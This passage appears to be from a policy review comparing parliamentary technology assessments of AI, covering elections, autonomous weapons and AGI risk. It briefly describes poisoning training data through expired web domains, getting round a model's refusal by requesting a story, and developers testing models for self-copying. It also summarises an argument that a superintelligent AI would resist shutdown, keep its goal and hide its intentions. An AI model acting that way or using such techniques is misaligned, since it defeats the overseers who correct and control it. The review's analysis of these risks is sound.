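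| Netherlands (Rathenau Institute) | One party used ChatGPT to draft ideas for its programme; chatbots advised spreading fear and fake news | Public bodies must assess the impact of generative AI before using it | Two members filed a motion written by ChatGPT; a committee held a class on it | Companies control the technology and don't put public values first |
| Austria (Institute of Technology Assessment) | None confirmed in campaigns; critics found a job-centre chatbot biased | Parliament's staff must label AI content and may not use AI for legal assessments | Some departments use AI for translation and coding | Deepfakes could quickly change how democracy works |
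| Switzerland (TA-SWISS) | An AI poster of an invented climate protest; a deepfake of a member of parliament | Several parties agreed to declare their use of AI; two large ones refused | Has piloted transcription and is testing a research tool and a chatbot | Deepfakes could influence referendums as well as elections |
| Japan (National Diet Library) | A candidate for governor of Tokyo used an AI newscaster modelled on herself | Guidelines for government and business, none for parliament | Live captions in the upper house | Unclear responsibility when politicians rely on AI |
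| United States (GAO) | None reported, as the GAO had not assessed the subject | Executive orders and guidance for agencies; four election or labelling bills not passed | The GAO is developing eight tools; the House has identified possible uses | Agencies had not met all the requirements for managing AI |

Governments differed most in how they treated their own employees' use of AI. In December 2023 the Dutch government barred its staff, in principle, from using tools such as ChatGPT without a government contract, unless they could show that the tool complied with the law. The Swiss federal government encouraged its staff to experiment responsibly. The Norwegian government wanted 80 percent of the public sector to use AI by 2025, although fewer than half of public bodies had any experience with it. Strict rules don't necessarily mean less use. Shortly before the Dutch decision, a government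 survey found that many employees were already using ChatGPT and similar tools to write code, summarise documents and simplify letters to the public.

Reactions to political deepfakes also differed between Switzerland and Catalonia. In October 2023 a Swiss member of parliament circulated a video in which another member appeared to contradict her convictions. The member depicted filed a civil and a criminal complaint, and the media covered the case widely. A few months earlier, a Catalan party had made a fake video of Spain's prime minister apologising for his policies, and in 2024 another Catalan party put an AI image of him kissing a Catalan separatist leader on its campaign poster. No party reported either to the electoral board. This may be because the Catalan fakes were more obvious, as few voters would believe the prime minister had posed for the poster.

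In Japan, candidates used AI to represent themselves rather than to attack opponents. Besides the AI newscaster, one candidate in Tokyo had a system that answered voters' questions by phone or on YouTube, imitating the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Commentators thought this could make campaigns cheaper, but voters might struggle to know what a candidate was really like or might receive messages the candidate never intended. Labelling the output would not solve these problems, because a voter who knows they are talking to a machine may still not know whether the candidate agrees with its answers.

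The GAO did not discuss dependence on foreign AI, which is unsurprising because the leading companies are American, but it was a central concern for the Norwegians. They reported that Norway's new supercomputer would have a capacity of 17 petaflops, compared with 300 for a Swedish machine and 6,000 for a Danish one. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) The real gap is probably smaller, because the two larger figures appear to be for the less precise arithmetic that AI needs, and Norway's for the more precise arithmetic that scientists use.

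### What the comparison can show

The number of incidents in a chapter depends heavily on who was looking for them. In Poland, the research institute NASK monitors social media and had identified more than 540 fake AI-generated recordings and images since the start of 2024, using the likenesses of 170 public figures. The Austrian office had no such count and relied partly on a few press articles with hints of AI use. The Polish count therefore doesn't show that Polish politics had a bigger problem.

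The clearest example is the American entry, in which the GAO reported no incidents because it hadn't studied the subject, although voters in New Hampshire had received phone calls in January 2024 in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

The chapters also vary in length, from about five to 13 pages, and in who wrote them. The Austrian and Dutch authors work at research institutes, and the Japanese authors work at a parliamentary library. A committee of Lithuania's parliament wrote that country's chapter, and it described its own proposal for new parliamentary rules on AI as "an important step" toward fair and ethical use.

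The summary is less reliable than the chapters. According to the summary, Switzerland was close to introducing live AI interpreting in parliament, but TA-SWISS reported only that one chamber had agreed to consider a project for committee meetings. The summary also lists the Netherlands among countries where parties have guidelines on AI in campaigns, but the Dutch chapter mentions only a 2021 code on the transparency of online political advertising. The chapters contain slips too. The Norwegian office wrote that public bodies had registered 130 AI projects, but its figures for four ministries add up to 307.

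The Dutch contribution has some of the best evidence on elections because it reports tests rather than anecdotes. Before the European elections of June 2024, the news programme Nieuwsuur and the research group AI Forensics asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to design campaign strategies. Some of the answers recommended misleading statistics and fake news. Google and Microsoft then tightened the restrictions on Gemini and Copilot, and AI Forensics tested both again. Gemini refused 98 percent of election questions. Copilot blocked 90 percent of those in English but only 28 percent of those in Dutch. A government could raise this difference between countries with Microsoft.

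On most other subjects, the report is more useful as a list of things that have happened at least once and of rules that other parliaments might copy. Luxembourg's parliament, for example, adopted a charter under which any use of AI must bring measurable benefits and must never have replacing staff as its main purpose. Some entries may be out of date, so they are worth checking. The 2023 executive order that features prominently in the American chapter lasted only three months after the report came out.

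### What the other annual reports add

The 2023 report is the only other one since 2016 to have AI as its main subject. The 2018 report described AI as one of the most hotly debated technologies on the horizon. Since 2024 the network has moved on to energy and sustainable mobility, but its members are still interested in AI for their own work. At a meeting in April 2026, their directors discussed how they use AI tools.

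EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has 15 contributions and covers democracy, health, education and work. Most contributors concentrated on one of these areas, so their chapters are harder to compare than those in the 2024 report. National circumstances explain some of the choices. The Dutch contributors wrote about work during severe staff shortages, which employers hoped generative AI might help ease. The Norwegian contributors wrote about democracy and feared a loss of trust, which is unusually high in Norway. In an OECD survey, 77 percent of Norwegians said they trusted their government, compared with an average of 47 percent across OECD countries.

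The 2023 report mainly adds the views of members of parliament. EPTA's offices asked them six questions about generative AI, including how it might affect democracy and jobs. Most described it as a tool with both benefits and risks. On democracy, they mostly mentioned risks, especially disinformation and bias. They were more balanced on jobs, expecting AI to replace tasks rather than whole occupations. Several thought schools would have to change their exams, and one German member said teachers want to know the learners' skills rather than the AI's.

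These answers are not a survey of parliamentary opinion. In Austria, members of an advisory board received the questions just as the summer recess was starting, and only two of a possible five, a Green and a Social Democrat, replied in time. The summary does not give the total number of members who replied.

The technical parts are badly out of date. The Catalan contributors wrote that language models had very shallow reasoning abilities and lacked common sense, and the summary repeats the point about reasoning. That assessment of their reasoning is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs that OPECST heard about in 2026. In the conference notice, EPTA (2023) had asked whether generative AI might be a peril "even for human existence", but the report itself was mostly about more immediate problems.

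### Norwegian, Dutch, Swiss and Austrian studies

Four of the offices have published substantial AI studies of their own. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, the Norwegian Board of Technology found that public bodies wanted to use AI but struggled to find suitable uses, lacked skills and were unsure what the law allowed. It proposed a national incubator to develop tools that many bodies could share, and a strong coordinator for the EU's AI Act, which will also apply in Norway. It also proposed a permanent working group to settle common questions, such as how reliable a chatbot must be before it advises citizens. This is a practical idea, because the GAO's accountability framework leaves such thresholds to each agency, which may not have the expertise to set them.

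The Rathenau Institute wrote its 2023 study of generative AI at the request of a ministry rather than parliament. It reviewed the technology, its risks and the gaps in existing law. It wanted authorities to be able to take harmful applications off the market, and it called for a public debate on whether generative AI is desirable. The Dutch government drew on the study for the strategy it published in January 2024. The institute then prepared a letter telling parliament that the plans were too vague and that regulators needed a clearer division of labour and more capacity.

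TA-SWISS has published two large studies. In the first, from 2020, Markus Christen and colleagues recommended stricter rules for governments than for private organisations wherever AI might affect citizens' rights. They warned of "servility to machines", meaning that officials might defer to a computer's answer. In the second, from June 2024, Murat Karaboga and colleagues examined deepfakes. They wanted online platforms to be required to delete or block a reported deepfake when there is good reason to think it illegal, and to let users appeal unfair removals. They also advised every Swiss organisation to plan its response to a harmful deepfake. Such a plan is useful even if platforms ignore the law, because a company or ministry can deny a fake much faster than it can get one removed.

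In 2020, Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) studied a program for scoring job seekers that the country's employment service was preparing to introduce. Kolleck and Orwat later used the same program as an example of discrimination against women. The dispute was still going on in 2023, when Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for further inquiry.

The ITA's largest recent study in this field is on generative AI and democracy. The institute first alerted parliament to the subject in a short paper in May 2023. Parliament ordered a full study in spring 2024, and the ITA announced the final report in March 2025. According to the ITA's *Generative AI* (2025), the researchers proposed a parliamentary commission of inquiry on democracy and AI, a code of conduct for politicians who use AI, and citizens' forums across the country. They also suggested a "democracy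 platform" to collect examples of useful AI in politics.

Their strictest proposal was a general ban on using AI to microtarget voters, which means sending people different political messages based on data about them. In the interim report of June 2024, the ITA had listed microtargeting among the possible uses of AI in everyday political work, before assessing the obstacles. It now argued that parties could use the technique to influence voters secretly. The fear is reasonable, though EPTA's members had found no lasting effect of AI on an election only five months earlier. A ban would also be hard to enforce. The Dutch data protection authority, which also considers microtargeting dangerous, had warned that it is hard to monitor what parties do online. It thought the EU's planned rules for the companies that provide the service would deal with the problem closer to its source.

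## What did the assessments say about military AI and autonomous weapons?

TAB, POST and the GAO have all studied military AI. TAB and POST focused mainly on weapons that choose their own targets and on whether governments should limit them, while the GAO examined whether the US Defense Department manages its AI well.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Selecting a target means finding it, identifying it and choosing it over others. This definition, which the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop.

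In the German Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl of TAB compared this definition with others. New technology might soon make a definition based on technology obsolete. A definition based on human control is hard to check, because inspectors would have to test the operator as well as the machine. A definition based on functions is simple, but it covers some weapons that armies have used for decades.

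Governments also expect the definition of autonomous weapons to determine which weapons a treaty would restrict, so they tend to prefer one that suits their own arsenals. The academic Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a House of Lords committee that defining these weapons had become increasingly politicised and that universal agreement was unlikely.

TAB used a narrower description. Its autonomous weapon carries out missions with little or no outside human control and can respond sensibly to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. In TAB's view, no such weapon existed in 2020. Three examples show how much the choice matters:

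| System | How it works | Does it select and engage targets by itself? | Does it fit TAB's description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, such as Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS | Radar detects and classifies incoming rockets, and the system shoots them down | Yes, if no one has to approve each shot | No, it does one well-defined job |
| Loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy drone | Flies over an area, searches for certain radar signals and dives onto the source | Yes | No, it follows a fairly rigid program |
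| Targeting aid | Software proposes a target and a person approves the attack | No | No |

Even the Harpy's status as an autonomous weapon is open to dispute. The Defense Department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. A Harpy operator could claim to have selected all radars of a certain type in a certain area as such a group, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. Grünwald and Kehl found the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons unconvincing, because the department did not explain what selecting a target involves and a semi-autonomous weapon could have all the technical abilities of an autonomous one.

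The targeting aid falls outside both definitions, but the person's approval may not mean much. Many campaign groups and some governments want "meaningful human control", which requires the person to have adequate information about the attack's purpose, context and effects, to actively start the attack, and to be accountable for the results. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target actively starts the attack by pressing a button, but probably doesn't have adequate information about it.

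### TAB on the technology and the law

The Bundestag's research committee commissioned TAB's study in 2017. TAB obtained three outside expert opinions, on technology, security and ethics, and added its own research. Most of the work was complete by the end of 2018, nearly two years before publication, so the account of the technology was already becoming dated when members received it.

TAB estimated that at least 30 countries had advanced combat drones and ten had used them to attack. The drones could fly and navigate by themselves, but people normally fired their weapons by remote control. Armed forces wanted more autonomy because an autonomous weapon doesn't need a radio link and can react faster than a person. Operating without a radio link is especially important under water, where communication is difficult. In American trials, 103 small drones released from a fighter jet had flown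 as a swarm, and 13 boats with one human supervisor had surrounded another boat.

Machines were much worse at interpreting sensor data. One drone that searched for objects at sea could distinguish only water from things that were not water. TAB also described how software can omit uncertainty from its reports. It may find that a heat signature is a 95 percent match for a certain tank and then report it simply as an enemy tank, so a person or machine deciding whether to fire would not have that information about uncertainty.

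International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and attackers must choose the means that harms civilians least. States that have joined the relevant protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check a new weapon against these rules before they use it.

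TAB thought autonomous weapons might be able to choose the least harmful means, but doubted that they could meet the other requirements in the foreseeable future. Besides reliably recognising soldiers, a weapon would have to judge their intentions, for instance when a wounded soldier tries to surrender with a gesture or a few words. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still, because the two have no common unit of measurement.

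These doubts rested partly on the AI of 2018, which had little knowledge of the world. Language models now have a great deal, which weakens this part of TAB's argument. But an enemy will try to deceive a weapon, and good results on ordinary tasks don't show that a model would judge reliably when someone is trying to deceive it.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines don't get tired, frightened or vengeful, and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves, so they might commit fewer war crimes than people do. Opponents reply that killing people through a purely technical process treats them as objects, which violates human dignity. Better technology would not answer this objection, though TAB noted that the objection depends on demanding philosophical assumptions that not everyone accepts. Responsibility is also a problem, because a court may be unable to hold anyone accountable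 for an unlawful attack that no one controlled. TAB found that doubts clearly outweighed support in the ethical debate, but that ethics alone could not settle the matter.

### TAB on stability and arms control

Governments might go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of risking their own soldiers. TAB thought this argument applied mainly to conflicts with much weaker opponents, since an equally strong opponent could retaliate.

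A greater danger is what some experts call a "flash war", in which one side's system mistakes something for an attack and responds, the other side's system responds to that, and the fighting escalates before anyone understands how it began. Commanders who fear this may also be tempted to strike first. TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), a four-page English summary, also presents the opposite argument, that autonomous reconnaissance could give leaders more information and more time to think.

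Nuclear powers deter one another because each can retaliate after a first strike. Autonomous weapons might one day find missile silos or submarines, wait nearby undetected and destroy them on command. According to TAB, the fear that a rival was developing such weapons could undermine deterrence even if they never worked.

TAB discussed several steps Germany could take. The first concerns the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

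| Option for Germany | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working within the CCW | Germany and France had already proposed a political declaration as a first step | Every member must agree, so the weapons may spread before the talks succeed |
| Form a coalition outside the CCW, as other states did to ban landmines | It does not need everyone's consent, and more states may join later | It would hardly help if the leading military powers stayed out |
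| Give up such weapons unilaterally | It would set an example and fit the importance of dignity in German law | To be credible, Germany would have to bring its research funding and export policy into line |
| Tighten export controls | Existing agreements already cover some components | Companies develop much of the technology for civilian use |
| Start international talks on arms races and crises | Informal talks could lead to binding agreements | No suitable forum existed |

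Any agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy depends mostly on software. A drone that needs a person's approval today might not need it after an update, yet it would look exactly the same.

TAB advised Germany to continue its work in the CCW and to look for progress elsewhere if the CCW moved too slowly. It warned that the chance to limit autonomous weapons was gradually disappearing. The advice was fairly direct for an office that usually just sets out options, though it was close to what the German government was already doing. The Bundestag's Enquete commission, which reported the same month, went further and supported an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

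### POST's briefing and the UN talks

POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) is far shorter than TAB's study but covers more kinds of technology, including surveillance and data analysis. It also discusses the effects of automation on military staff. It cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences. The UK has one such system, Phalanx, and a missile called Brimstone that can search a set area for vehicles and strike them.

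POST also pointed out that unarmed software that helps identify targets raises many of the same ethical issues as a weapon. The functional definition does not cover such software. A person who relies on it may stop considering other information, a habit known as automation bias. POST reported that governments could preserve some human control by limiting how long a weapon operates and over how large an area.

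The briefing includes evidence on escalation and attitudes that TAB's summary lacks. In a war game by the research organisation RAND, widespread use of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, partly because decisions came faster. A war game can show how this might happen, but not how likely it is. In a 2019 study of 197 British defence staff, 34 percent had generally positive views of armed forces using robots that make their own decisions and 37 percent had negative ones, a difference of about six people. A poll of 19,000 people in 28 countries found 62 percent opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, but the group that commissioned it, Stop Killer Robots, campaigns against them.

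POST reported that most states in the UN talks wanted new rules, while the UK, the US and Russia considered existing law adequate. The British government promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in attacks, and some campaign groups wanted to know what this meant in practice. As usual, POST did not say whether the UK should support a ban.

The CCW's expert group was due to submit elements of a possible agreement to a review conference in November 2026. Because members decide by consensus, a binding treaty would still need the support of states that prefer to rely on existing law.

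Politicians have been more willing to take a position. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* says the House of Lords committee that heard from Watts agreed in principle with the government's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with military AI, but concluded that the government had fallen short of it in practice. The European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons in September 2018. STOA's main AI studies, however, concern civilian uses, and the AI Act excludes military systems.

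### The GAO's reports on the Pentagon, 2022 and 2023

In February 2022 the GAO reported on AI for weapon systems, after interviewing officials from more than 20 parts of the Defense Department. Most of the AI meant for combat was still in development, and the department had trouble getting data to train it. A program that detects enemy submarines, for example, needs many labelled images of them, which are hard to obtain. The department also had trouble fitting AI into older weapons and persuading its staff to trust it.

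A month later the GAO examined the department's AI strategy and found that none of the department's nine AI-related strategies and plans fully described the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. The department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones, and the department had not settled who was responsible for what when several of its parts worked together. It agreed with all seven of the GAO's recommendations.

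It has since carried out six of the seven recommendations, partly by including the four principles of the GAO's accountability framework in a new strategy. The seventh, on roles and responsibilities, was still open in August 2026. Officials expected to finish it by April 2027, five years after agreeing to it.

For a June 2023 report, the GAO asked private companies what they consider when buying AI, then looked for similar guidance in the Defense Department. The companies first checked whether they needed AI, made a business case, protected their access to data in the contract, and tested what they bought. The GAO found no department-wide guidance and recommended that the department and the three military departments write some, according to Fox News. They agreed. HSToday quoted the GAO's concern that the department might spend money on AI that did not suit each service's needs while facing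 enemies who also had AI.

Another GAO report that year found that the department could not identify who belonged to its AI workforce and had not made anyone responsible for doing so. FEDweek mentions operating lethal autonomous weapons as one of the jobs the department would need these people to do. The GAO examined whether the department had enough suitable staff, not whether it should have the weapons.

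### The 2026 survey of ten AI projects

In its October 2026 report, the GAO examined whether the department was following its own "Responsible AI" policy, which is supposed to make AI safe and trustworthy and so speed up its adoption. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six "tenets" in 2021 and in 2022 listed 64 tasks for carrying them out.

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

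- Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.
- Seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets.

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 percent of them. The GAO warned that the results might not apply to the rest. The answers came from the organisations responsible for the projects, which makes their admissions more convincing than their assurances. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep checking a system in use, which is worrying even if other projects are better.

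Some problems were outside the organisations' control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies did not reveal enough about their models.

The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive for most or all of the survey period. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

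The office in charge was also understaffed, with only three of its ten authorised positions filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials thought it unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 were still unfinished.

The GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter, to stop it from lapsing again, and address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. The GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. This stronger step was reasonable, because the department had agreed in 2022 to define roles and still had not done so.

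Meanwhile the department's priorities had changed. Its January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force and for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The GAO reported this change but did not assess whether it was wise.

### Why the offices asked different questions

The offices' mandates explain much of the difference. The Bundestag's committee asked TAB for a study that included ethics, international law and arms control. A Senate committee asked the GAO to review how the department implements and oversees its Responsible AI guidance. In such an audit, the GAO can report that an office has three of its ten authorised employees, but it has no similar standard for judging whether a machine should be allowed to kill.

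National circumstances probably mattered too. Germany had no armed drones when TAB published its study, so the Bundestag could still discuss the weapons before the army depended on them. The US was the leading developer, and the committees that asked for the GAO's reports were preparing laws on Defense Department spending.

But the GAO's mandate doesn't rule out the European question of how to limit autonomous weapons. If a committee asked, its technology assessment team could set out policy options. Without such a study, members of Congress can learn from the GAO whether the department follows its rules on AI, but not whether those rules are strict enough. The department could hire all ten people, give the council a charter and finish all 64 tasks, and still approve a weapon that TAB would expect to break international law. Members of the Bundestag can learn from TAB's study what the rules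 might be, but not how well their own armed forces supervise the AI they already use.

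## What did the assessments say about AGI and catastrophic risk?

Most of the offices have treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human extinction as remote possibilities, or have only reported that experts disagree. They took catastrophic risks more seriously when those risks did not depend on AGI. TAB, for example, considered how autonomous weapons might undermine nuclear deterrence. In 2023, two senators asked the GAO directly about extinction, and it has publicly answered only a small part of their question.

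### Four responses

STOA was the most explicit in setting the subject aside. *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), a short briefing for members, compared self-replicating robots, which might have extreme effects on humanity "centuries from now", with tools that diagnose cancer early. It called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future", noted that the diagnostic tools already existed, and said the two had little in common except the name AI.

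That separation has become harder to defend. By October 2024, several companies had told the GAO that they test whether their generative models can copy themselves, and these are the same general-purpose models that customers use for everyday work.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Left out | The GAO's October 2024 report on generative AI, as far as extinction is concerned |
| Reported as other people's views | The GAO's 2018 forum report; STOA's 2018 essays; POST's 2023 explainer |
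| Judged unlikely or distracting | OPECST in 2017 and 2024; the German Enquete commission in 2020; STOA's 2019 briefing |
| Treated as a risk to manage | TAB's 2020 study of autonomous weapons; POST's forthcoming briefing, judging by its plans |

The Enquete commission's judgement was partly a matter of scope, since it had chosen to study existing and near-term systems.

EPTA mentioned the danger to human existence in its 2023 conference notice but did not make catastrophic risk a theme of its 2024 questionnaire, so it does not fit neatly into any row.

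The "flash war" that TAB discussed could start without AGI and would kill people on a catastrophic scale if it became nuclear.

### The senators' thirteenth question

Markey and Peters wrote to the GAO about three weeks after AI industry leaders publicly warned of a risk of extinction. They worried that increasingly powerful AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, that someone might use it to launch nuclear weapons, and that new hacking techniques could expose essential infrastructure. They also cited a poll in which more than a third of researchers said AI development could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

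Their thirteenth question was about risks of injury, death or other outcomes, "up to human extinction". It therefore covered several ways AI could cause disaster, only some of which involve AI acting outside human control. The table matches all 13 questions to the GAO's later reports.

| Question | What the GAO did with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure of training data and model designs | October 2024: found that companies disclosed few details of their data |
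| 2. Disclosure of testing and auditing | October 2024: listed common practices without judging them |
| 3. Commercial pressure to shorten testing | Not covered in October 2024 |
| 4. Poisoning of training data | October 2024: answered |
| 5. Extraction of private data from models | October 2024: answered briefly |
| 6. Getting round a model's safeguards | October 2024: answered |
| 7. Theft of models | Not covered in October 2024 |
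| 8. Workers who label data | Not among the five risks highlighted in April 2025 |
| 9. Harm to vulnerable people | April 2025: covered harm to people in general |
| 10. Environmental effects | April 2025: answered |
| 11 and 12. Federal agencies' use of generative AI, and the frameworks that guide it | July 2025: covered use, and difficulties in managing it |
| 13. Risks up to extinction | Narrowed, with extinction left out |

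The GAO explained some of the technical questions in detail, including how an attacker can poison training data by buying expired web addresses that developers still collect text from, and how a user may get around a model's refusal by asking for a story instead of instructions.

In October 2024 the GAO mentioned that developers test their models for weapons risks, hacking and self-copying, but it did not report any results or explain how an AI that copies itself might harm anyone. It also announced a report on the effects of generative AI on society and the environment, which was the natural place to discuss whether AI could cause human extinction.

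In the summary of its April 2025 report, the GAO mentioned unsafe systems and risks to national security, but not extinction or loss of control. It did not explain the omission there, and it had not done so in October 2024.

The GAO may have settled the matter with the senators' staff. The senators had offered to adjust the study, and a GAO official told FedScoop in July 2023 that the office would soon meet congressional staff to discuss its approach. Such an agreement would be proper, but other members of Congress can't tell from the October report or the April summary whether the GAO found the evidence on extinction too weak or didn't look for any.

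The GAO has since returned to the senators' question in its December 2025 Spotlight and its November 2026 report on undercover tests of chatbots, but has mostly narrowed it to how people might misuse AI.

### STOA's essays for and against fear

On October 19, 2017, STOA held a workshop on whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI, with speakers who openly disagreed about the risk of extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened it by arguing that life is getting better and will probably continue to. Four other speakers responded, and then wrote the essays in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). Boucher (2018) explained in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* that scholars from different disciplines struggle to find a common language, which makes their disputes hard to resolve. STOA therefore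 let each author argue in their own way.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley was the most dismissive of the four. According to STOA (2017), he argued at the workshop that AI "does not, and will never, have the general intelligence" to seriously threaten humanity. He defends this view with three "laws" in *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), the Spanish edition of the essays.

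Bentley claims that intelligence develops only under pressure, so AI will become only as intelligent as people force it to be. A program that reads number plates, for example, will not become more intelligent, even if it can modify itself, unless someone gives it new and harder problems. That may well be true of such a program, but AI companies are deliberately setting their models harder and harder problems. Bentley's premise therefore doesn't rule out that people who are trying to build AGI will succeed, even though it rules out a simple program becoming more intelligent by accident.

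Bentley then argues that more computing power is not enough, because each kind of problem needs its own structure. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm outperforms all others on every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to find, and one method might still do well on most of the tiny share that people care about. The statistician Olle Häggström, another of the four authors, points out that the human brain is already a general problem-solver. Bentley describes the brain as many specialised structures working together, but a general intelligence can have many parts.

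Bentley's last law is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing. A program that recognises ten colours can distinguish at most ten kinds of object. If it also recognises ten shades, there are 100 combinations, and with 100 features of this kind there are 10 to the power of 100, far too many to test. Testing would therefore slow AI development more and more as AI improved, but only if developers waited until they had tested everything, which they don't. In October 2024 the GAO reported that developers admitted their models were not fully reliable, while one company had a model with more than 200 million weekly users.

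Häggström objects above all to Bentley's certainty. He cites a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2050, with answers spread over the whole century and beyond. He concludes that superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly surpasses people across the whole range of intelligence, might come in decades, in centuries or never, and that uncertainty about the date doesn't mean it is far off. Bentley distrusts such forecasts because earlier ones failed. In 1961, for example, the computing pioneer Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Such failures are a good reason to doubt any confident prediction, including Bentley's "never".

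### Would a superintelligent machine be dangerous?

Pinker's objection was different. He doubted that a superintelligent machine would do anything dangerous unless someone designed it badly.

Häggström argues that it might, from two premises. The first is that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine could still have a goal that seems stupid to people, such as making as many paper clips as possible. The second is that certain intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal. A machine can't make paper clips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. For similar reasons it would try to acquire resources, keep its goal unchanged, and hide its intentions until it could overcome resistance. Häggström accepts that no one has proved this theory the way one proves a theorem, but considers it plausible enough to take seriously.

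Pinker replied at the workshop that a machine would destroy people to survive only if people gave it survival as a goal, and that the solution was not to build such stupid systems. Häggström thinks this misses the point, because on his theory a machine would adopt survival as an intermediate goal whether or not anyone had programmed it to. People would have to give it suitable goals before it became superintelligent, and working out how to do that could take decades. Bentley also expects AI to be harmless, because people will shape it to their needs as they have shaped cats and dogs. But people bred dogs over many generations and could control the dangerous ones, and they might not be able to control a machine more intelligent than they are.

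Pinker also argued that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more threat might make people give up. Häggström (2017), in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, thought the event had gone reasonably well but disagreed with Pinker's case against discussing the risk publicly. In the collection, he replies that silence could be fatal if the risk is real, and that if it isn't, the argument about overwhelming the public is unnecessary. If no one knows, he argues, people should discuss it openly and try to find out.

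Häggström (2024) later gave Pinker's worry more weight, accepting in *On optimism and pessimism* that an overly gloomy message could discourage researchers and politicians. He is most concerned about people who believe that companies or countries will never agree to hold back, since this belief gives each company or country a reason to race ahead and so helps to make itself true.

The other two authors sided with neither Bentley nor Pinker. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, argued that AI could speed up useful work, help people cooperate on a larger scale and free them from jobs they don't want, but only if technical, ethical and political problems were solved first. He acknowledged that humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits.

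The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made 15 recommendations to the EU, beginning with a European charter on AI and then a global one. He feared that without common safety standards, research would move to the countries with the weakest rules. He also wanted researchers to work out when they should abandon a line of research, such as work on systems that rapidly improve themselves and do not reliably share human values. He reasoned that expensive precautions can be worthwhile even against unlikely dangers if enough is at stake.

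The collection's foreword is less balanced than the essays or Boucher's introduction. In it, María Teresa Giménez Barbat, the member who had asked for the event, warned against legislating on problems that don't exist and gave superintelligence as an example of an exaggerated fear. STOA did not drop the subject completely afterwards, since Boucher (2020) describes a later study that covered both current and "speculative" AI techniques.

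### OPECST's three steps

In France, de Ganay and Gillot had dismissed imminent superintelligence as a fantasy in 2017. Seven years later Sabatou and colleagues devoted about a dozen pages to AGI and extinction, because some AI specialists were themselves worried. Their main argument has three steps:

1. AGI is possible but not at all certain.
2. A "singularity", in which AI overtakes people, is possible but less likely than AGI.
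3. A threat to human existence from the singularity is less likely still.

The order is right if each step depends on the one before it, but members can't judge the size of the risk from it. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving, leads to a singularity in half of those cases, and ends in catastrophe in a quarter of those, the risk is 10 percent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25), which is much lower than the chance of AGI but still alarming. The rapporteurs gave no figures, so they might have meant 10 percent or one in a million. They also considered only disasters that follow a singularity. Most of the dangers that Markey and Peters listed, such as help with biological weapons, don't require one.

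The rapporteurs were not entirely consistent about AGI either. They wrote that no rational analysis justified predicting it in the short or medium term, but on the next page they wrote that it becomes fairly likely if models keep improving as developers add data and computing power. They stressed that this trend is only a conjecture and that progress might level off.

The rapporteurs also linked the "techno-pessimists" who give these warnings, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, to transhumanism, a movement that wants to improve human nature through technology. They said these people offer a false choice between a moratorium on AI research and merging people with machines, and that some would profit from the merger. Musk's company Neuralink, for example, makes brain implants. The rapporteurs concluded that such warnings rest mostly on transhumanist beliefs, not science, and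 repeated OPECST's 2017 call to demystify AI.

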